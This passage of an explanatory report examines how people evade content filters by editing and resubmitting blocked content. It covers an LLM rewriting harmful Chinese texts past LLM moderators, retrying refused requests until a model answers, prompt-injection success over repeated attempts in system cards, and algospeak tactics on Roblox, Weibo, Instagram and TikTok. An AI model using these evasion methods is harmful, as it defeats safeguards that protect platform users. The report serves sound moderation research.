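| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The averages also give a rough estimate of how often rewriting worked on texts that a moderator had caught at first, which are the ones that matter for edited resubmission. The leading models caught 61.6 percent of the originals and missed 38.4 percent. Even if every missed text also succeeded after rewriting, those texts would account for only 38.4 points of the 80.3 percent success rate. The remaining points, about 42, must come from texts that the moderators had caught, so rewriting got at least two thirds of those through.

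Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, perhaps because some items were much harder than others. Average success against the leading models was above 80 percent in 139 of the 229 clusters, while other clusters remained fairly resistant. Among categories, success was lowest for abuse, at 62.5 percent, and highest for pornography, at 91.7 percent. But the rewriting model may also have stopped producing new kinds of edits, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

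Extra training on 5,000 real posts, half labelled harmful by experts and half harmless, made little difference to the small models. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2 to 89.1 percent against one model but rose slightly against the other two. Training on a fixed set of examples apparently does little to help a small model detect harmful posts that an attacker keeps altering in response to its classifications.

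When the researchers took 1,000 final rewrites developed against one leading moderator model and sent them unchanged to another, between 49 and 55 percent succeeded. A platform might therefore see only the finished version of a message that someone had refined elsewhere.

#### How far the figures reach

The success count depends on the comparison model, which the researchers checked against human judgment. People agreed with the model on 228 of the 272 passing rewrites it had accepted as still harmful, but they also found a harmful meaning in 128 of the 166 it had rejected. By that standard, the model wrongly rejected more rewrites than it wrongly accepted. The count also covers only the results of a shared strategy, while a real submitter can stop as soon as any version of a particular message passes, even if the same strategy failed on similar messages.

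Other features of the test made the moderators look weaker than a platform's whole defence might be. The texts came from people who had already beaten a filter, so even the 38.4 percent figure does not show how much ordinary prohibited content these models miss. All the texts were in Chinese, which offers writers many ways to disguise words, and the results may not carry over to other languages. The moderators' written reasons gave the rewriting loop more information than most users get. The moderators judged each text with no record of earlier ones or of the account that sent it. A cluster of 22 texts takes more than 250 submissions over twelve rounds, which a platform might well notice if they came from one account.

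The study did not measure false positives. A moderator could score perfectly on this test by blocking everything, so the ranking in the table does not show which model would be the best filter.

Success also depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. The main results used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the researchers chose partly because it was less cautious about such requests. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, its rewrites succeeded for 73.0 percent of requests, compared with 39.9 percent for Qwen3-32B and 12.3 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or produced a harmless text for 79.5 percent of requests. About 60 percent of its real rewrites succeeded. Refusals by the rewriting model can thus remove most of the threat, but only from submitters who can't switch to a more compliant model.

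### Why an unchanged request can get a different answer

Resending identical text to a moderation classifier is usually pointless, because it gets the same score. Resending the same request to an AI model can produce a different result when the model writes its own refusals, because generating text usually involves some randomness.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Jian and colleagues set their moderators' temperature to zero so that identical texts would get identical verdicts, and set the rewriting model's to 0.7 so that its rewrites would vary.

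Suppose the ticket forum has an AI assistant that helps members write posts but has instructions not to write resale offers. When a member asks for one, the model gives a 97 percent probability to first words that begin a refusal and 3 percent to first words that begin an answer. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so a reply that begins as an answer will often continue as one. If the member sends the same request in ten separate conversations, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one reply will begin as an answer. The formula fits this case closely because each reply is a fresh draw with the same *p*.

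Chance can also affect a refusal classifier that checks the model's answer, because the answer can differ on each attempt even if the classifier scores identical answers identically. Even at temperature zero, small rounding differences on a busy service can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. The request may also differ if the app adds search results or stored memory that have changed since the last attempt.

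This randomness helps someone who retries but makes it harder to learn from a single verdict. When an edited request succeeds, the submitter needs several more tries to find out whether the edit worked or they were lucky. Developers who test their models by sending each prompt once have the same problem, because they learn little from one refusal about what would happen on the twentieth try.

### Success after several attempts in system cards

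Some developers now report this in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. The figures mostly concern prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect someone else's AI agent by hiding an instruction in content the agent will read, such as an email. They show how quickly a low failure rate can add up over repeated attempts, but they don't measure how often a refused request succeeds when its author resends it.

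The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives prompt injection success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the success rate would be 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after 100. The first estimate is fairly close, but the second is far too high, presumably because some targets were much harder than others.

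More recent models resist repeated attempts better. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card with results on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected from public competitions for a benchmark. The attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1 percent of cases on one attempt, 0.7 percent within ten and 1.0 percent within 15. For the older Fable 5, the figures were 0.6, 4.9 and 6.5 percent. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2 percent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

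Fable 5.1 did far worse against attacks that Gray Swan had optimised for the test itself. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against Fable 5.1. Of these attempts, 9.26 percent succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, whereas it would almost certainly have done so in all 40 if every attempt had a 9.26 percent chance of success.

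Anthropic also tested an extra safeguard, probes that check the results of an agent's actions for hidden instructions before the model uses those results. The table shows how well the probes worked against a stronger version of the attacker, on models that reason before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with probes |
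|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% → 12.8% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% → 34.1% | 40 → 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% → 18.2% | 40 → 40 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes stopped four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still got through in every scenario. This is unsurprising, since the attacker had 200 attempts, each with an 18 percent chance of success. The probes would help much more against someone who could make only a few attempts. A developer could make the probes look like a near-solution by publishing only the first column of figures, while the second column alone would make them look almost useless.

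Anthropic describes this as a highly permissive test, because real attackers rarely know the exact target in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. The results also depend on which model answers after a classifier blocks a request. In the stronger test, classifiers sent about 64 percent of requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

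Results also vary with the kind of task. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test in February 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. In the September test of computer use, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, in 2 of 14 scenarios.

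Few companies publish figures on how attack success rises with repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026, only Anthropic's included them. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks, and Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it appears. After one AI assistant withstood about 6,000 attempts at prompt injection, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. Even if each attempt had a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, the formula gives a 5 percent probability that all 6,000 would fail. The next person to try would then have a 50 percent chance of succeeding within about 1,400 attempts, without any better method.

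## What people do after a filter blocks them

A filter that lets through one edited message in fifty is fairly safe if almost everyone gives up after the first block, but not if a few people keep trying. Platforms have records that would show how many people persist, but they rarely share them, so outsiders mostly work from public evidence such as chat messages, removal notices and page histories.

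### Retries in Roblox chat

Kaushik and colleagues assembled the most direct record. Roblox gives researchers no way to download chat, and messages disappear from the screen after a while, so the team recorded 336 hours of on-screen chat on public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025. They then used software to read the text in the video. When they checked it against two hours of footage transcribed by hand, the software had recovered about 92 percent of the messages. The collection contains roughly 2 million messages from 105,214 players. Depending on the game, Roblox had fully or partly masked 3 to 6 percent of them.

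The recordings show messages only as they appeared after masking. If Roblox had masked a whole message, the researchers saw a row of number signs and had to infer the content from what the player wrote next. The software also tended to read number signs as the letter H or the digit 4, so the researchers needed rules to tell a masked word from a typed scream. The count of masked messages is therefore approximate.

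To see how players reacted, Kaushik and colleagues chose players with at least seven masked messages, spread across the four games and across high, medium and low shares of masked messages. They read these players' messages and the surrounding chat until several players in a row showed no new way around the filter. By then they had covered 12,612 messages from 94 players.

The habits they found are easy to illustrate with the ticket forum. Suppose its filter has just blocked "Selling two tickets".

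| What the player does | Equivalent on the ticket forum |
|---|---|
| Splits the message over several lines | "Selling", then "two", then "tickets" |
| Rewords it | "Two spare seats going" |
| Respells a word, using other letters or symbols | "Selling two tikets" |
| Uses an abbreviation or code word | "Selling two tix" |
| Tests variants to see what passes | "tix", then "tkts", then "what you show at the gate" |

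Splitting messages was the most common tactic in the table, perhaps because consecutive lines in a fast chat appear one below the other and readers can easily join them. Testing variants is the closest to the deliberate search that theorists of spam filtering had in mind. One player tried an abbreviation, commented on the filter and then kept giving hints until the meaning was clear.

Some players wanted to get past the filter to insult each other or talk about sex, while others wanted to share a phone number, a city or a first name. A child who rewords a sentence to share a first name may see nothing wrong with it, but Roblox has good reason to restrict personal details, because the person asking could be an adult looking for a victim.

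We can't use these 94 players to estimate what share of all players try to evade the filter. The average player in the recordings had less than one masked message, but everyone in this group had at least seven, so a player who dropped the subject after one masked message could not have been selected. Kaushik and colleagues also chose players to find as many kinds of evasion as possible, not to measure how common evasion is. The recording software switched servers every hour, so it captured only a small part of most players' time in the game.

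In the full collection, a small number of players accounted for most of the masked messages, though some of them may have just talked more. Even so, the typical player's reaction to a block probably matters much less to Roblox than the reactions of a few persistent players.

### Who stops and who tries again

Studies of Reddit and Wikipedia cover far more people in less detail. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million notices from 2021 to 2025 in which moderators or bots told Reddit users why their content was removed. The notices went to 9.3 million users, or about 1.3 per user.

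Zhou and colleagues compared users' activity before and after a removal and estimated the probability that they would withdraw, resist or comply. Users count as withdrawing if their posting drops more steeply than it does for 95 percent of Reddit users in ordinary fluctuations. They count as resisting if an unusually large share of their later posts is removed. Everyone else counts as complying, meaning they keep posting and rarely have anything removed.

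Most people complied after a removal. When content was removed for being harmful or illegal, the average probability was 76.5 percent for compliance, 14.5 percent for withdrawal and 9.7 percent for resistance. When it was removed for bad formatting, the probability was 87.8 percent for compliance and 8.1 percent for withdrawal.

Bots sent 86 percent of the notices. People who received a notice from a bot were less likely to withdraw than those who received one from a human moderator's personal account (by about 7 percentage points) or from an account shared by a team of moderators (by 8.5 points). The gap was larger for serious violations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take automated notices less personally. This is plausible, but the study only observed behaviour and did not ask people for their reasons.

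The figures are weaker evidence about edited resubmission than their size suggests. About half of the notices concerned the account itself, for instance because it was too new or had too little karma (Reddit's reputation score), which rewording a post doesn't change. Only about 131,000 notices, or 1 percent, concerned harmful or illegal content.

The study's method can also count undetected evasion as compliance. If a moderator removes a ticket offer and the seller posts a disguised version that nobody notices, the seller counts as compliant, because they are still posting and have had nothing else removed. A seller who instead abandons the account and opens another counts as having withdrawn. The 9.7 percent therefore includes only people whom moderators caught again, not those who evaded moderation successfully.

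Retries are easier to see on Wikipedia because it keeps a public history of every page. After an editor or a bot reverts (undoes) a change, the person who made it can edit the page again. In *VEWS*, Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian (2015) compared 17,027 users whom administrators had blocked for vandalism with 16,549 other users who registered during the same period in 2013 and 2014.

| Behaviour | Vandals | Benign users |
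|---|---|---|
| Edited the same page again after a revert, at least twice in a row | 27.9% | 13.4% |
| Did so at least three times in a row | 12% | 2.9% |
| Share of edits made after a revert that survived | 32.2% | 89.9% |

The first two rows give shares of users, and the third gives a share of edits. Vandals were about twice as likely as benign users to persist through two reverts and four times as likely to persist through three. The biggest difference was in how other editors received the new edits. They accepted about nine in ten from benign users, presumably because those users had fixed whatever was wrong, but only a third from vandals. Benign users were also more likely to discuss their edits. After editing the same page twice in a row, they moved on to a discussion page or another non-article page 31 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for vandals.

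Persistence is still weak evidence against any one person. Half of the users in this study were vandals, a far higher share than on most websites. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are vandals. At the rates in the table, about 14 vandals and 127 of the 950 benign users would persist through two reverts, so nine in ten of the persistent users would be benign. Even among those who persisted through three reverts, about four in five would be benign.

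Wikipedia vandals also don't need to disguise their text, because they can restore the same version and wait for somebody to remove it again. The study therefore measures how often people keep trying, whether or not they change anything. People facing an automatic filter would have to change the text, and some would probably not bother.

### Substitutes that spread

People who want to get past a filter can also learn from each other. In the earlier example of a filter that stops 98 percent of attempts, one person needed 35 attempts for an even chance of success. If 35 people try one version each, and their attempts are independent, the group has the same chance, but nobody looks persistent because each person has tried only once. Once one version passes, everyone who sees it can copy it.

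In algospeak, substitutes for blocked words that get past a platform's filter generally stay visible and are picked up by other users, while those the filter catches disappear. Readers also have to recognise a substitute, which limits how far it can differ from the original, but they get better at this as they see it more often.

In *Tweeting Under Pressure*, Chen, Zhang and Wilson observed the process on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. For 44 days in the spring of 2013, they repeatedly downloaded the posts of 280,250 users, mostly people who commented on posts by politically active celebrities. They later checked which posts Weibo had removed. They could tell because Weibo's error messages distinguished censored posts from posts that users had deleted themselves.

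The researchers found newly invented substitutes in 11 of the 37 trending topics they identified. Some were homophones, which are especially useful in Chinese because many characters share a sound. Others were lookalike characters, names partly written in Latin letters, or descriptions that only people following the story would understand. In a topic about a Beijing taxi driver and President Xi Jinping, for example, users replaced the driver's name with "Beijing taxi driver".

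Substitutes were most common where censorship was heaviest. In the two most censored topics, they appeared in 63 to 97 percent of posts and comments, depending on the group of users. They were rare in moderately censored topics. In the taxi topic, the driver's name and its substitute were equally popular at first. Ten hours after Weibo began removing posts that used the original words, use of the substitute rose sharply and use of the original declined.

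Hardly any of the surge in substitute words came from individuals changing their wording after a block. Only about 9 percent of users wrote both the original word and a substitute within the same topic. The rest chose one form in their first post or comment and kept to it. The surge came from people who joined later and used the substitute from the start. Chen and colleagues caution that they saw such a clear surge in only one topic and can't rule out another cause.

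*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) reported that homophone versions of censored posts stayed up three times as long as the originals and that native speakers could still understand them.

#### Spelling variants on Instagram

The best evidence that a ban itself leads people to disguise their spelling comes from Instagram, which in 2012 banned or restricted several hashtags used to promote eating disorders. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014 that contained one of 17 such hashtags or a variant spelling, and found 672 variants.

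They measured each variant's edit distance from the original, which is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. On the ticket forum, "tikkets" would be at distance 1 from "tickets", and "tikkitz" at distance 3. Variants became more common on Instagram after the ban, with the greatest growth among those at distances 3 and 4.

Twitter did not restrict these hashtags, and only 15.0 percent of 4,043 tweets from about the same period contained a variant, compared with 51.9 percent of the Instagram posts. After the ban, the share of posts with variants rose by 13 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. Of the 608 tweets with a variant, only 23 had one at a distance greater than 1, so most of the variants on Twitter may have been ordinary typos or plurals.

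The difference between the platforms is large enough that the ban probably explains much of it. But the exact size of the difference is uncertain, because Instagram's ban also kept researchers from searching directly for many of the original hashtags. They had to find posts through other tags, which may have made variants look more common than they were. The two platforms also had somewhat different users.

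As on Weibo, newcomers drove the change. People in their first ten weeks of posting under these hashtags used variants further from the standard spellings than established members did, and established members tended to return to the standard spellings. Posts with more distant variants also received more likes. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may use extreme spellings to show that they belong or to claim a hashtag as their own, and that some may be banned users who have returned with new accounts and are being more careful.

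The first two explanations have nothing to do with getting past a filter. A spelling that people adopted to get around a ban can become a sign of group membership, and they may keep using it even if the platform lifts the ban. This makes it hard to tell from the spelling alone whether someone is trying to evade a filter.

When platforms block a new variant, users invent another or adopt an ordinary word that platforms can't block without also removing harmless posts, according to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026). On the ticket forum, sellers might all start writing "umbrella" for "ticket". The filter could then block every post about umbrellas, including posts about lost ones, or let the offers through.

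Short videos make this even harder, because the meaning can come from combining images, music and on-screen text that are each harmless alone. Shaveet and colleagues want clinicians and people who know the community to keep updating a collection of such videos for training detectors. They are still building the system, so there are no results yet on whether detectors could keep up.

### Acting on guesses

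People who use algospeak often don't know what the filter blocks. Steady trial and error, as in the padlock example, requires clear feedback on each attempt. But on a large platform, a post can disappear or fail to reach an audience for many reasons, so its author has to guess why.

Interviews with 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022 give a good picture of what people do after a filter blocks them. The interviewers collected 70 examples of algospeak from news articles and social media, searched TikTok for videos that used them, and wrote to 198 creators. The 19 who agreed to talk had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ life, race, comedy and books.

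Many of the creators had learned by posting videos and seeing what happened. Some had also studied TikTok's rules or copied other creators. Most had concluded that TikTok scanned captions, hashtags and on-screen text for certain words, and several suspected it also scanned the audio. One whispered sensitive words for this reason. Several disguised the same word in more than one part of a video as a precaution.

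Creators did not always agree about what TikTok's filters block. One discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others thought they had to disguise the subject. Another felt unable to write the word "white" even when talking about a favourite colour. TikTok has called such fears misplaced, noting that many popular videos discuss topics related to sex.

Creators could go on believing a false theory about which words get videos removed. If a creator changes one word in a video that TikTok has removed, reposts it, and the second version stays up, the creator will naturally credit the new word. But the first removal may have followed a complaint from another user, which several of the creators interviewed suspected had happened to them, and the original might also have stayed up if reposted. A creator who always uses the substitute from then on won't discover the mistake. Other creators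 then see the substitute and take it as evidence that the original word is forbidden.

Chen and colleagues found no sign, in their data or in users' online complaints, that Weibo censored comments for their subject matter, yet substitute words were more common in comments than in posts. In the most censored topics, 44 percent of comments used a substitute even when the post they answered used the original word. Users also began inventing substitutes as soon as a topic started to trend, before any visible censorship. Some were presumably being cautious, while others may have found the substitutes funny or copied other users.

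The frequency of algospeak is weak evidence of how often filters fail. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation. The poll measured what people believe and do, but some of their original wording would have passed anyway, and some of their substitutes were presumably blocked.

### Evasion or self-protection

People who want to break a reasonable rule use the same techniques as people whom a filter has treated unfairly. Some cases are fairly clear, such as an adult on Roblox who respells a request for a child's phone number to evade a rule that almost everyone would support.

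The case for restricting posts that encourage eating disorders is also strong, and some of the people who evaded Instagram's ban were at serious risk. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that posts with variant spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider eating disorder community. The university's researchers concluded that the ban had made matters worse. They suggested keeping the hashtags searchable and showing links to organisations that can help.

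Their comparison doesn't establish that the ban made anyone more unwell, though. Learning new spellings takes some effort, and those most attached to the community may have been the most willing to make it and could already have been in worse health before the ban. The finding does suggest that banning words can drive away casual users while leaving the people the platform most needs to reach somewhere harder to find.

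The TikTok creators describe the opposite problem. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok had removed a video for harassment because it contained the word "harassment", but had left up videos that disguised the word. A sex educator had a video with an anatomical diagram removed but kept seeing explicit material that TikTok had left up. For these creators, algospeak was a way to correct for a filter that mistook discussions of abuse for abuse itself.

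These are the creators' own accounts, and the interviewers had no access to TikTok's reasons for any removal. The sample also favours sympathetic cases. The interviewers left out videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism, and only about one in ten of the people they contacted took part. The interviews are good evidence that self-protection is a motive, but not of how common it is compared with other motives.

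Political posts on Weibo are harder to classify because the answer depends on what one thinks of the rule. To Weibo, a homophone for a banned name is evasion, and the law requires the company to act. Many people elsewhere would see the same post as ordinary discussion of the news. If a test measures only whether a filter catches disguised posts, a filter that censors more effectively will score higher.

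People who disguise hashtags about the same subject can have different motives. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to summarise the descriptions of TikTok videos with misspelled or coded hashtags about eating disorders. Most of the summaries centred on recovery and mental health awareness. People in recovery evidently used the disguised hashtags too, perhaps because they expected TikTok to restrict anything that named the illness.

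But a description can mislead. Someone promoting an eating disorder has good reason to write about recovery in the caption and put the real message in the images or sound, where Shaveet and colleagues say much of this content now appears. The summaries would miss that message.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) counts how often ten evasive hashtags appeared together with more common ones. The ten were used 636 times, just over half of them alongside a recovery hashtag. These figures are only a rough guide, because the total includes a video more than once if it had several of the ten hashtags, and a recovery hashtag doesn't prove good intentions.

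Individual hashtags also vary widely around the average. One misspelled hashtag appeared 61 times, 55 of them with the recovery hashtag. Another appeared 39 times, fewer than 10 of them with the recovery hashtag and all 39 with one that people use to vent about eating disorders. If TikTok blocked all ten misspellings, it would cut off many people who were writing about getting better, and some of them would probably invent another.

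## What platform transparency reports show

Large platforms regularly publish transparency reports that show how much content they removed, how they found it and how many users appealed. Some of these reports are voluntary, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish moderation figures at least once a year, or twice a year if they have more than 45 million users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026.

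None of the published figures shows how often people get blocked content through by editing it. Several are relevant, but most of these are easy to misread.

### What the removal figures count

TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.4 percent of all videos published. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), automated systems detected 97.4 percent of the violations, and TikTok removed 99.5 percent of the videos before any user reported them and 92.7 percent within 24 hours.

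TikTok also publishes the share of removed videos that nobody had viewed. In Kenya this was 92.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025, according to HapaKenya's *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement* (2025). Removing a video before anyone sees it is almost the same as blocking it, so this figure comes closest to the situation of someone who edits a video after getting a verdict. But if that person uploads a second version and TikTok catches it too, TikTok counts it as one more removed video, just as it would count a stranger's first.

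The share of removals reported as automated depends on whether a company counts detection or decisions. A video that software flags and a person then removes would count as automated detection but not as an automated decision. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said in its DSA report for the first half of 2026 that it had removed around 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1 percent of them automatically, without human review.

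Totals also depend on what a company counts. TikTok (2025) reported removing 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025. Global Dating Insights gives a figure of 112 million for the second half, but that total included comments for the first time, along with violations of TikTok's advertising and shop policies. The fourfold rise therefore does not show that people broke the rules, or resubmitted content, four times as often.

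### Why a high proactive rate cannot reveal evasion

Companies often emphasise the proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as the content the company found and acted on before any user reported it, divided by all the content it acted on. Content that Meta never acted on is missing from both numbers.

Suppose members of the ticket forum send 100 posts offering tickets for resale. Software catches 88, users report 2 more, and 10 stay up. These posts could come from 100 sellers who tried once each, or from 10 sellers who each kept editing until a version stayed up.

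| | 100 sellers, one post each | 10 sellers, ten versions each |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by software | 88 | 88 |
| Removed after a user's report | 2 | 2 |
| Never found | 10 | 10 |
| Proactive rate | 88 of 90 = 98% | 88 of 90 = 98% |
| Sellers with an offer still up | 10 of 100 | 10 of 10 |

In the right-hand column, every seller got past the filter, yet the forum could still report that it found 98 percent of violations proactively. The rate would stay at 98 percent if another hundred offers got through unnoticed. Failed attempts can even raise it, because each blocked version counts as another removal by software. Meta gives a similar example, in which spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If Meta spots the link before anyone reports it, the proactive rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, even though the detection technology does not change.

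Policy changes can also affect the proactive rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that in 2025 the company began relying more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. That should lower the rate for those violations even if the software is as good as before.

When Meta started publishing figures on the hate speech it removed, it had found only 23.6 percent of it before users did. By 2021 the figure was over 97 percent, but Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) warns that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta prefers to measure prevalence, the estimated percentage of views that go to violating content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 percent in the second quarter, or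 7 to 8 of every 10,000 views.

Prevalence is a better guide to evasion because it includes content the filters missed. Meta estimates it by labelling samples, so the estimate depends on whether labellers recognise disguised content and on how they work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to changes in reviewer training and workflows. It also says Meta is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the labelling model misses the same disguised posts as the filter, Meta could underestimate prevalence.

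Because prevalence is based on views, it also gives little weight to content with a small audience. A resale offer seen by twenty members barely affects the figure, even if one of them buys.

### Stated error rates

False positives give honest people a reason to edit and retry. Meta publishes what it calls enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the first half of 2026 it averaged around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, so about one removal in twelve was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content in the third quarter of 2025. These figures are compatible because Meta removes only a small share of what people post. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that it removed less than 1 percent of all content in that quarter, and if a tenth of those removals were wrong, the mistakes would amount to less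 than 0.1 percent of all content. The error rate among removals is more useful here because only people whose content Meta removed have a reason to resubmit it.

The DSA reports also cover false negatives, because very large platforms must state both the precision and the recall of their automated tools. Recall is the share of violating content that the tools catch, which is 88 percent in the forum example. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The figures for Meta, TikTok and YouTube follow.

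| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' content | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 96.27% | 99.96% |

If the reported recall of 52 percent is correct, Facebook's tools miss almost half of the violating content, which a proactive rate would not show. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100 percent. Accuracy can be this high despite low recall because it is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and nearly all content is acceptable. If 200 of the ticket forum's 10,000 daily posts are resale offers, a filter that allows everything is 98 percent accurate.

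YouTube's recall for users' content is harder to believe. It would mean that the tools catch fewer than 2 of every 1,000 violations, while YouTube's tools for advertisements catch nearly all violations. Trujillo and colleagues say that this contrast raises questions about how to interpret and compare these metrics. YouTube may well have used an unusual definition of recall. Ranking the companies by recall would be a mistake until they explain how they calculated their figures.

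Readers could learn little about resubmission from even a sound recall figure. Recall, like prevalence, depends on people recognising the violations that software missed. It also combines everyone who breaks a rule, and most of them may not try to disguise what they post. In the table of ticket sellers, recall is 88 percent in both columns.

Averages can also hide large differences between groups of users. According to EFF, documents Frances Haugen leaked from Meta showed that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time. That figure is several years old, but many honest people would retry in a group with such an error rate. The DSA requires very large platforms to break down their error rates by language, but only for the EU's 24 official languages, which do not include Arabic. TikTok and YouTube broke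 theirs down by country instead.

### Appeals, reversals and suspensions

TikTok reinstated around 6.3 million videos after successful appeals in the second quarter of 2026, about 3 percent of the number it removed. Across online platforms in the EU, users submitted 165 million internal appeals in two years, and platforms reversed their decisions in 30 percent of cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Neither percentage is an error rate, because the first leaves out wrongly removed videos whose authors never appealed, and the second covers only users who chose to appeal, many of whom presumably had a good case.

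Someone who edits a blocked post and gets it past the filter has no need to appeal. A platform where rewording usually works could receive few appeals even if its filter makes many mistakes. A fall in appeals might mean that the filter has improved, or that users have learned to get around it.

Appeals are also difficult to match to removals. Google's *Transparency Report* listed 482,453 appealed YouTube videos in the quarterly figures available in March 2025. Creators have 30 days to appeal, so the total includes some videos that YouTube removed in the previous quarter. Meta has changed what it counts as an appeal. When it could not review appeals during the pandemic, it let some users register disagreement instead. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company left these responses out of its appeal figures until 2022.

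Suspension figures don't reliably show how often people edit and resubmit blocked content. The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, and the reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has a section for these suspensions. But a person can be suspended for posting ten unrelated illegal items without editing any of them, and someone who gets an item through on the third attempt may never reach the limit.

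Some companies count blocked attempts to open accounts. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US business stopped nearly 65 million spam accounts at creation in the second quarter of 2026. Apple rejected more than 1.1 billion fraudulent customer accounts in 2025 (Apple, 2026). These totals don't link one attempt to another, so a thousand rejected accounts could be the work of a thousand people or of one script.

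The DSA also created a public database of moderation decisions. Platforms must explain these decisions to the users affected and send a record of each explanation to the database. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. The records contain neither the moderated content nor anything that identifies the user, so outsiders cannot tell whether two records concern versions of the same post.

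Even the counts are unreliable. TikTok's own report gives 259 million removals and other restrictions that it made on its own initiative under its terms, but the database has 169 million. For users' content on YouTube, the report gives 30 million and the database has 170,000.

### Rejected apps in the App Store

Apple reviews apps before allowing them into the App Store, and publishes how many submissions it rejects and how many it approves after a rejection. Its transparency report is therefore the closest regular publication to a record of resubmission. The 2024 figures below come from MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025) and the 2025 figures from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*.

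| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 7.77 million | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 1.93 million | 2,093,244 |
| Approved after rejection | 295,109 | 387,087 |
| Approvals after rejection per 100 rejections | 15 | 18 |

We can't read the last row as a success rate for resubmission, because developers may submit the same app several times. If Apple rejects an app four times and then approves it, that probably adds four to the rejections and one to the later approvals, although the developer eventually succeeded. The figures also include updates to existing apps, which accounted for nearly 800,000 of the 2025 rejections, compared with over 1.2 million for new apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026).

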